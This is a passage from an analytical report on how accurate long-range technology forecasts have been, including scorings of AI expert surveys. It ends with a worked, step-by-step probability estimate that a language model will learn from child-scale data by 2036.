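- Beating the best Go players after a human's number of games: 10%, and it hasn't happened, so (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

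The average score is 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Three milestones are too few to judge the survey by, but they show how much a confident mistake worsens the score.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. For example, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. A judge therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of someone who assumes that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

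Most long-range forecasters never gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate either measure for them. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who gets half of their predictions right has excellent calibration if they were 50% sure of each one, but terrible calibration if they were 90% sure.

### Japan's 4,320 topics

Japan's Delphi surveys, which look about 30 years ahead, provide one of the longest records. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that twelve panels of experts judged all 4,320 topics from the five surveys up to 1992 and found that about 70% had come true at least in part. But the panels didn't compare the expected year with the actual one, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. A development expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success.

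The words "at least in part" matter even more. In *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, compared the surveys about 20 years after each was done. Of the topics in the 1971 survey, 28% had fully come true and another 36% had partly done so. For the 1992 survey, the figures were 10% and 58%, so its success rate is 68% if partial successes count and 10% if they don't. The loose and strict criteria for IBM's forecast differ in much the same way.

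It is unclear why the share of full successes fell. Technical obstacles became a more common reason for failure from one survey to the next, while social obstacles were more prominent in the early surveys. The later surveys also included more basic science, which may be harder to finish on time.

Some forecasts failed because a better idea replaced the technology they named. In 1992 experts expected an international network by 2004 using ISDN, a way of sending data over telephone lines. The panels recorded this forecast as unrealised because an alternative technology had arrived. It would have counted as a success if judged only on whether countries could exchange data. The same problem arises in deciding whether IBM predicted a result or a method.

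Experts surveyed shortly before February 1997 estimated that scientists would be able to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. That month, a Scottish laboratory announced that it had cloned Dolly the sheep. Yokoo blames this error partly on the use of the median, which hides the minority who see a breakthrough coming. But experts were too optimistic about drugs to stop cancer from spreading, and postponed the expected date in every survey.

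The panels relied heavily on expert opinion. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a newer evaluation of the 1990s surveys by the Institute for Future Engineering. The institute looked for published evidence on every topic that seemed to have come true, and sent experts a questionnaire only where no objective answer was possible. This method is better because an expert who worked on a technology may remember it as more successful than it was.

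### Why other studies disagree

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the lowest success rate. The study had 310 verifiable forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). With the 30% margin, 38–39% of the forecasts made up to ten years ahead were right, but only 14% of those made 11 or more years ahead. Accuracy is unlikely to fall that sharply in a single year, so the success rate for ten-year forecasts is probably between those figures.

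Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, used the same margin in 2018 but found a success rate of only 35% for forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The later study covered population and energy as well as technology, but that can't explain the gap, since its success rate for technology alone was 37%. Open Philanthropy's preference for rigorous documents may explain some of the gap.

Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while people who used quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in measured data, were best at predicting when. In Mullins's study, 48% of the forecasts from quantitative trends were right, compared with 16% of those from expert opinion. But almost all of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the think tank RAND, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general.

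Kott and Perconti (2018) got a very different result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications from the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. Each scientist graded only forecasts in their own fields and could give partial credit. The average grade was 0.76. 81% of the forecasts were right if a grade of 0.5 or higher counts as right, and 73% were if the grade must be above 0.5.

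Kott and Perconti reached 89% by counting every forecast that pointed to a direction in which researchers had made significant progress and were still investing. By that standard, a forecast of a weapon that nobody has managed to build can count as a success. The standard is defensible for choosing research projects, and the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise argues that a technology forecast can succeed without being accurate. But the 89% is irrelevant to deciding whether a system will exist by a certain date.

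Kott and Perconti graded leniently for their other figures too. A technology passed if it was available in 2020 or earlier, so a forecast could be off by 15 years and still count as right. A tested system counted even if nobody had deployed it. They excluded vague statements and turned "it is possible that" into "will", so forecasters got full credit when things they had only thought possible appeared, and full blame when they didn't. They graded before 2020, so a few technologies may still have arrived in time. Like most researchers in this field, they didn't count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

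In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists grade 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book by the 30% rule and judged 12 (38%) right.

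| Study | Forecasts | Who judged | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoo | 4,320 topics from 1971–1992 | Twelve expert panels | Happened at least partly, at any date | About 70% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310, up to and beyond ten years | Analysts using published evidence | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, at least ten years | Analysts, usually with two or more sources | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
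| Albright | 100, about 33 years | Technologists and futurists | Good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, about 20–30 years | Ten army scientists | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Despite their different rules, these researchers all found that forecasts about computing did better than most others. Albright's panel approved about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications. Kott and Perconti's judges gave forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than most, and the Japanese panels found more full successes in information technology and fewer in transport and energy.

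Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the high rates to one-shot learning, because a forecaster in 2017 could predict how much computing power a laboratory could afford but had no comparable trend for predicting when someone would find a new way for machines to learn.

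### Panels that grade themselves

Every January, a committee of the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, gives letter grades to technologies it expects to matter that year. It later meets again to assess its predictions. In *Success in the Rear View* (2024), it gave itself an A because 20 of its 21 predictions had changed by less than one standard deviation.

This is a weak test because the committee mainly compared its January grades with its own grades from later in the year. If its members were too enthusiastic about a technology both times, the comparison would show a perfect forecast. The forecasts also covered less than a year, and opinions don't usually change much in a few months. The committee did admit to some misses, including its predictions about the metaverse and managing misinformation.

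Forecasters can grade their own work more credibly if they fix the list of predictions and the dates in advance. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, did this on 1 January 2018 with predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), the first of a planned 32 annual reviews, Brooks left the original text unaltered and added comments in a separate column. Readers who disagree with the grades can check them against the complete original list.

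Muehlhauser found few long-range forecasts that were even that disciplined. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies ever went back to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to care about being right. Hardly any of the studies had a usable baseline either, and without one, a 70% success rate could reflect great insight or easy predictions.

The best experiments on forecasting provide little evidence about long-range forecasts. Most questions in Philip Tetlock's later tournament had horizons of one to six months, and in his earlier study of political experts, "long-term" usually meant three to five years. Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn little from the existing record about forecasts ten or more years ahead. That is a bit too pessimistic for this report's purpose. Although the studies can't show how good forecasters are, they do show how much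 measured accuracy depends on the criterion used to judge it.

### Two scorings of the 2016 survey

The 2016 ESPAI avoids many of these problems because it recorded probabilities for a fixed list of written milestones. In February 2023 Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the median answers of respondents who had supplied years. He judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones, while the experts had expected about nine by then. The experts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

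Levermore then tested whether earlier or later dates would have scored better. The experts would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had divided all their waiting times by 1.5. So as of early 2023, they had judged the overall pace well.

They had done much less well at picking the milestones. Suppose someone expected nine of the 32 by then but had no idea which, and gave each a 28% chance. With ten met, that person would have scored

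(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.22

So the experts' separate dates for each milestone improved the score by less than 0.01. Levermore saw more skill because randomly shuffling the dates among the milestones scored 0.31. But that was a single shuffle, and it scored worse than average. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts deserve a little credit for knowing which milestones were easy and which were hard.

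Levermore also worried about having rounded the probabilities down, for example from 14% to 10%. Linear interpolation between the experts' answers gives 0.22, so the rounding made little difference.

Individual rulings affected the score more. Levermore first scored the experts at 0.19, then changed the verdicts on the video game StarCraft and on explaining game moves after readers objected. Another disputed milestone was writing a high-school history essay that would earn good marks. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do this, but the chatbot had come out too late to count. Counting the essay milestone as met would have raised the score to 0.24, slightly worse than the score from giving every milestone a 28% chance.

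Alexander graded the same survey a few months later and counted six milestones that AI reached before the experts' median date and six that were late. By the years in Alexander's table, eight were late. Five were still overdue, including folding laundry and the game *Angry Birds*, and three had arrived between half a year and a year late. The correction doesn't change the conclusion much, since six early and eight late are still fairly balanced.

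For the 2022 survey, Alexander counted nine milestones that had arrived early and none that were late. None could have been late when Alexander was writing in June 2023, because the survey's earliest median date was 2024, so the count doesn't show that accuracy had collapsed. Better evidence of inaccuracy is that eight of the nine happened before the date by which experts had given them a 10% chance of happening. If those dates had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early.

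As with poker, respondents were partly overlooking things AI had already done. But within three months of the survey's end, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which experts expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

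Alexander's tables also disagree about two milestones: making a new view of a scene from a video and transcribing speech as well as a person. The table for the 2016 survey says AI had met both by 2022, while the table for the 2022 survey says it had met neither. If both had happened, the later survey should have 11 early milestones instead of nine. If neither had, the earlier survey should have four early and eight late, and its respondents begin to look too optimistic. Levermore judged that both had happened, so the first reading is more likely. Either way, it would be unwise to base an argument on the difference between six and eight milestones.

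Both scorings were done too early to detect the survey's largest errors. In 2023 the experts received nearly perfect marks for predicting that the Putnam and publishable theorems were decades away, but AI has since met the Putnam milestone and probably the theorem one. Nearly half of the milestones had a median forecast of ten years and only came due in mid-2026, so a scoring now would have far more evidence to use.

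### Tournaments and shorter forecasts

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, including when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given only an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

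An event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in 12, so a single surprise doesn't prove much. But forecasters also underestimated progress on three tests of language models. Across the four questions, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Rapid progress in language models caused all four surprises, so they aren't independent mistakes, but they still show that people with excellent records elsewhere can miss a change of pace in AI.

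Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Part of the reason is that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This fits the older finding that trends predict dates better than opinions do.

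The same experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So they did not generally expect technology to arrive later than it did. AI laboratories could improve their models by spending more on computing, while carbon capture needed large plants and someone willing to pay for them.

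Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey roughly a year earlier. Most respondents had found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which tracks AI progress. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
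| Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, though the starting figures make some of them look better than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and that model alone raised the mathematics score from 2% to 24%. Forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were worse. Even this unusually confident group expected only about half the revenue the companies achieved. It also expected about three times as much public concern as there turned out to be.

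Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI that matches people at everything, but we can check whether they are stable. Alexander followed a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when fairly general AI would arrive. Users moved the expected date about 20 years earlier after GPT-3 appeared, then about 15 years later for no clear reason, then earlier again. At least one of those dates must have been badly wrong. On 56 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus users beat a simple statistical rule, but by a smaller margin than on questions in general.

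### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose success rate serves as a starting estimate. The choice of class matters even when later evidence is strong, because evidence multiplies the starting odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For example, the odds triple if someone finds evidence that is three times as likely when a forecast is going to come true as when it isn't.

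| Reference class | Starting estimate | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, more than ten years ahead | 14% | 33% |
| Fye and colleagues, six to ten years ahead | 38% | 65% |
| Kott and Perconti, information technologies | 87% | 95% |

Two people who agree on all the evidence could therefore arrive at 33% and 95% by choosing different reference classes. Someone who has already made up their mind about a forecast can usually find a respectable study to support their view, so there is good reason to choose the reference class before looking at the outcome.

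The best comparison for a ten-year forecast of a research advance depends mainly on the question. If a manager needs a system in a particular year, the studies with a 30% margin fit best, because they count a technology that arrives far too early or too late as a failure. If a government wants to know whether a line of research will lead to anything by a deadline, exactly when it does so hardly matters, and the Japanese and military records are a closer match. But those forecasts had around 20 years or more to come true, so the success rate over ten years should be lower.

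The 2016 ESPAI, in which researchers forecast specific advances in machine learning, is the closest match by subject. By mid-2023, eleven of its median dates had passed, and AI had met five of those eleven milestones, by Alexander's grading. The experts had given each milestone about a 50% chance of being met by its date, so this is good calibration, although any count from three to eight would have been unsurprising. This suggests taking such a panel's probabilities for the next few years roughly at face value. IBM's experts gave no probabilities, so this doesn't apply to their forecasts.

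A reasonable starting probability for a forecast like IBM's is a little over 50% under the loose criteria and 10–20% under the strict ones. The loose figure lies between the five in 11 from the 2016 survey and the 68% of Japan's 1992 topics that had at least partly come true after about 20 years. The strict range starts at the 10% of those topics that had fully come true and extends higher because topics in information technology did better than average. Both estimates are rough judgements, since no study covers exactly this kind of forecast. The gap between them is larger than most disagreements about how quickly AI is improving.

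Raising both figures because AI has recently beaten expectations would be a mistake. Levermore found that by 2023 AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and programming, but more slowly in games and robotics. The later surprises in mathematics involved work that a computer can easily check. Someone predicting when a robot will learn a task from one demonstration should give more weight to the laundry forecasts, which were too early, than to the olympiad forecasts, which were too late.

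## Making an updated forecast

AI still lacks data efficiency. IBM's experts wanted systems that a company could train on few examples. By 2025, researchers mostly discussed the problem as "continual learning", which means getting better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and keeping the improvement.

### What experts now expect

LEAP's eighth survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times what they would cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

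The dates in this forecast apply only if AGI arrives this century, so each percentage has to be multiplied by 0.8, the probability that it does. That gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% (not 50%) by 2050, and 50% by about 2057.

The definition covers what a system can do and what it costs, but not how much data it learned from, so a panel member could expect AGI in 2040 from a model trained on a quadrillion words. The survey also closed before most of the year's results in mathematics, so its forecasts may already be out of date.

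Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports another poll, a 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is often taken as evidence that the field expects new ideas. Many of the respondents may have had data efficiency in mind, but their answer doesn't identify what current approaches lack. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing, since reasoning models were only about six months old.

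Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, Patel argued that language models couldn't replace most office workers because they don't improve with practice. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

A contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), replied that continual learning would come years earlier than Patel thought, because AI would by then be speeding up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw the gap as a matter of degree, since AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each correction, but is improving at both. Greenblatt still expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

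By November 2026 Patel's forecast dates were much earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel attributes much of the change to mathematics. AI had become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and much of AI research consists of such problems. Patel had not concluded that models were learning from less data. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't do a video editor's job, and that models still lacked basic learning abilities. So the new dates are mostly a bet that automated researchers will fix this problem. Anyone who doubts that they will has little new reason to expect data-efficient AI sooner.

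Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about that bet in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo expects data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is automated. Erdil doubts that better AI can produce many years of progress from a fixed stock of computers and data, and gives a 10–20% chance that it will do so within three years.

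| Who, and when | What they forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any office job as easily as a person | Even chance by 2032 |
| *AI 2027* contributor, 2025 | The same | Even chance by the end of 2028 |
| Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Even chance by about 2057 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
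| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Some forecasts give even shorter timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

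Alongside the long estimate, Erdil makes some bold short-term forecasts. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online games shop Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. These forecasts resemble two of the 2016 milestones, and anyone will be able to check them a year from now. But Erdil set no limit on how much the AI could practice, so success wouldn't show that it needed only a little.

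### Fixing the claim

None of these people has forecast whether a model can learn language from only as many words as a child hears. This makes the claim useful for practice, because there is no expert's answer to copy. The numbers below illustrate a method, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

The claim is that by 31 December 2036 someone will publish a language model that meets these conditions:

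- It learned from text alone, using at most 100 million words and reading them no more than ten times.
- None of the text came from a model trained on more than that, and nobody wrote any of it to resemble the test.
- It scores at least 90% on the 2026 version of BabyLM's test of keeping track of things as they change.
- An independent group has repeated the result.

The first condition follows the larger English track of the BabyLM contest, which sets no limit on computing power. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) calls the contest's word counts developmentally realistic, though 100 million words is generous for a 12-year-old.

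Without the second condition, a large model could write the 100 million words and pass on much of what it had learned from trillions, or a team could fill the whole allowance with puzzles about objects in boxes. The choice of text probably matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better collections reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Some of the gain from better collections came from collecting more text, which the word limit rules out, but a team could still benefit from better filtering.

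The test describes a series of changes and asks for the result. If someone moves a key from a drawer to a box, the model has to choose the box. Guessing scores 20%, and the best of the 100-million-word models compared earlier scored 22.3%. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries from the 10-million-word track, with scores from 16.6% to 29.4%. So the claim looks far from settled, though a forecaster should check every 2026 entry before starting.

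The pass mark of 90% is arbitrary. The average score of a group of 12-year-olds on the same questions would be better, but someone would have to test the children first.

### A starting estimate from Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, worked out in the 18th century how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose that the chance of success is the same every year, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

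1 ÷ (n + 2)

For data-efficient learning, we can reasonably start counting at the end of 2015, when the handwriting experiment by Lake and colleagues made learning from few examples a prominent goal. That gives 11 years without success, from 2016 to 2026, so the chance for 2027 is 1/13, or about 8%.

For ten years, it is easier to calculate the chance of failing every time. The chance of failure is 12/13 in the first year, 13/14 in the second, and so on up to 21/22 in the tenth. When these are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels:

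12/13 × 13/14 × … × 21/22 = 12/22 ≈ 55%

The chance of at least one success is therefore about 45%. In general, the chance over the next *m* years is m ÷ (n + m + 1).

The 45% is only a starting point, because the rule takes no account of what the claim is. It gives the same figure whether the pass mark is 50% or 99%, and whether the limit is a hundred million words or a thousand, provided nobody has succeeded since 2015. It also gives an even chance of success in the first year anyone tries, which is far too optimistic for most research problems.

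### Three adjustments

The adjustments are easier to make in odds. The starting odds are 10/12, or 0.83.

**The record of similar forecasts.** Past ten-year forecasts suggested a starting probability of a little over 50% under loose criteria and 10–20% under strict ones. This claim lies between the two, since it demands a high score but needs only one research system to reach it. Suppose that puts it at 30%, or odds of 0.43. There is no obvious reason to trust either starting point more than the other, so the forecaster can take the middle by multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

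√(0.83 × 0.43) ≈ 0.60, or 37%

The forecast stays at 37%, even though AI has recently beaten many forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives good examples. In December 2024, the median answer from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. LEAP's experts did better in 2025, when Murphy and colleagues reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but it happened as early as September 2026. These examples don't raise the forecast because most of Todd's cases are test scores and revenues that AI laboratories were working hard to raise, whereas the laboratories have put much less effort into learning from small amounts of text.

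**Expert opinion.** Several well-informed people expect automated research to solve this kind of problem soon, which favours the claim. But they were answering other questions, the broad LEAP panel is much more cautious, and Patel's move had little to do with data efficiency. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 seems enough, and raises them to 0.90, a probability of 47%.

Scores on the test are barely above guessing. The best of the ten small-track entries beats guessing by 9.4 points. Even if that whole gain came in the four years since the contest began, gaining the remaining 61 points at the same pace would take about 26 years.

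However, a straight line is a poor guide to test scores, and Todd blames some of the misses on linear thinking. It may be especially poor for this test. Yang and colleagues note that a model can predict most ordinary sentences from nearby words, so training does little to teach it to follow an object through a story. Once a model learns to do this, it could answer most of the questions, and its score might jump. The trend counts against the claim, but less heavily than the 26-year projection suggests. Multiplying the odds by 0.5 brings them to 0.45.

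| Step | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.83 | 45% |
| Record of similar forecasts | 0.60 | 37% |
| Expert opinion (× 1.5) | 0.90 | 47% |
| Measured trend (× 0.5) | 0.45 | 31% |

The last two factors are judgements, so the 31% is no more certain than they are. The table is useful mainly because someone who disagrees can change one line and see how the 31% moves.

### How far the number moves

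The start year is the easiest input to manipulate. Someone could count from the founding of AI in 1956, deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, GPT-1 in 2018, or the first BabyLM contest in 2023.

| First year counted | Years without success | Laplace's rule | After all adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 70 | 12% | 16% |
| 2013 | 14 | 40% | 29% |
| 2016 | 11 | 45% | 31% |
| 2019 | 8 | 53% | 34% |
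| 2023 | 4 | 67% | 41% |

The range narrows from 55 points to 25 because the record of other forecasts, which doesn't depend on the start year, pulls every estimate towards 30%. The earliest and latest start years are also the hardest to defend. Hardly anyone in the 1960s was trying to teach a network language from 100 million words, so those years don't really count as attempts. Starting in 2023 ignores people who worked on the problem before there was a contest for it.

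The criterion matters more. Each version in the next table starts from 45% and uses the same factor for expert opinion, and only the other two judgements change.

| Criterion | Record | Factor for trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on the tracking test | 50% | 1 | 58% |
| 90% on the tracking test | 30% | 0.5 | 31% |
| 90% on all seven of BabyLM's language tests | 15% | 0.25 | 13% |

Two people could announce 58% and 13% for "AI that learns language like a child" and agree about everything except what the phrase means.

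The pace of research is harder to handle, because the factor of 1.5 for expert opinion already includes some hope of faster research. To avoid counting it twice, the forecaster should remove that factor first, which leaves 23%. If research then goes *s* times as fast as it has so far, ten years are worth 10 × *s* years at the old pace, and the chance becomes

1 − 0.77^s

| Pace of research on this problem | Chance by the end of 2036 |
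|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23% |
| 1.4 times as fast | 31% |
| Twice as fast | 41% |
| Six times as fast | 79% |

The second row shows that the factor of 1.5 was equivalent to assuming that research would go 1.4 times as fast. The last row roughly matches Patel's prediction that automated research will fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. A forecaster who gives a 50% probability to an unchanged pace, 30% to a doubled pace and 20% to a sixfold pace gets a weighted average of 40%.

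There is evidence of acceleration. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks had about doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

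Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting a fixed set of text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. If so, the old pace was unusually slow, and the new one won't last. Even if the new pace does last, OpenAI could use as much text as it liked, so the sevenfold speedup shouldn't go into a forecast about learning from little data.

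The most relevant evidence is a modest result from Zhejiang University, where Yang and colleagues had an AI system called Qiushi Engine run its own research programme on the contest's 10-million-word track, from reading papers to designing and testing new methods. It took first place in the public rankings of 8 September 2026. Its two models averaged 42.02 and 42.25 over the contest's nine measures, and the best entry from anyone else averaged 41.80. So AI can already do this kind of research at the level of the leading teams, but it hasn't yet found a large improvement. Experiments at this scale take little compute and a program can score them, so if automated research is going to produce rapid progress anywhere, a contest like this is a likely place.

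### Writing it down and revising it

A forecaster who records only "31% by 2036" loses most of the work behind that number. Other people need the full resolution criterion, the date of the forecast and a rule for borderline cases, such as a score of 89.6% or a contest that closes in 2030. The forecaster should also record the steps and factors, so that people can later see which judgement was wrong.

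Prominent people still make claims about AI that nobody can check. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

The record should also state what kind of number it contains. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates, by which they gave it an even chance, were somewhat later. Many readers had presumably taken the title as a median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also needed a correction, after readers noticed that it had presented forecasts of how the panel would vote as the probability of an outcome.

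A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecast of 31% gets a Brier score of 0.48 if the claim comes true and 0.10 if it doesn't, but either result could be luck. It is better to make forecasts for several dates and pass marks at once. With a constant yearly chance, 31% by the end of 2036 implies about 7% by the end of 2028 and 17% by the end of 2031. Adding pass marks of 50% and 70% for each date would make nine forecasts, some of which would resolve early enough to be useful. They would tend to succeed or fail together, so they would provide less evidence than nine independent ones.

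The forecast should fall as time passes without success. If 2031 ends without success, five of the ten years remain, and the chance of success in those years is about 17%, down from 31% for the full ten. A forecaster who still says 31% at that point has in effect become more optimistic and should be able to explain why.

A yearly review after the BabyLM results would catch most of the relevant news, with an extra review if a model passes 50% on the tracking test or a laboratory reports a tenfold reduction in training text. Suppose a model scores 60% on the test at the end of 2028, and the forecaster considers this three times as likely if the claim will come true as if it won't. Two years without success have lowered the chance to 26%, or odds of 0.34. Tripling the odds gives 1.03, or a 51% chance.

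Choosing that factor of three in advance helps because, after a surprising result, people tend to pick whatever factor produces the probability they already feel is right. Writing down in 2026 what a score of 60% would mean also helps check the original forecast. If no likely result before 2036 would change the forecast much, it probably wasn't based on evidence.
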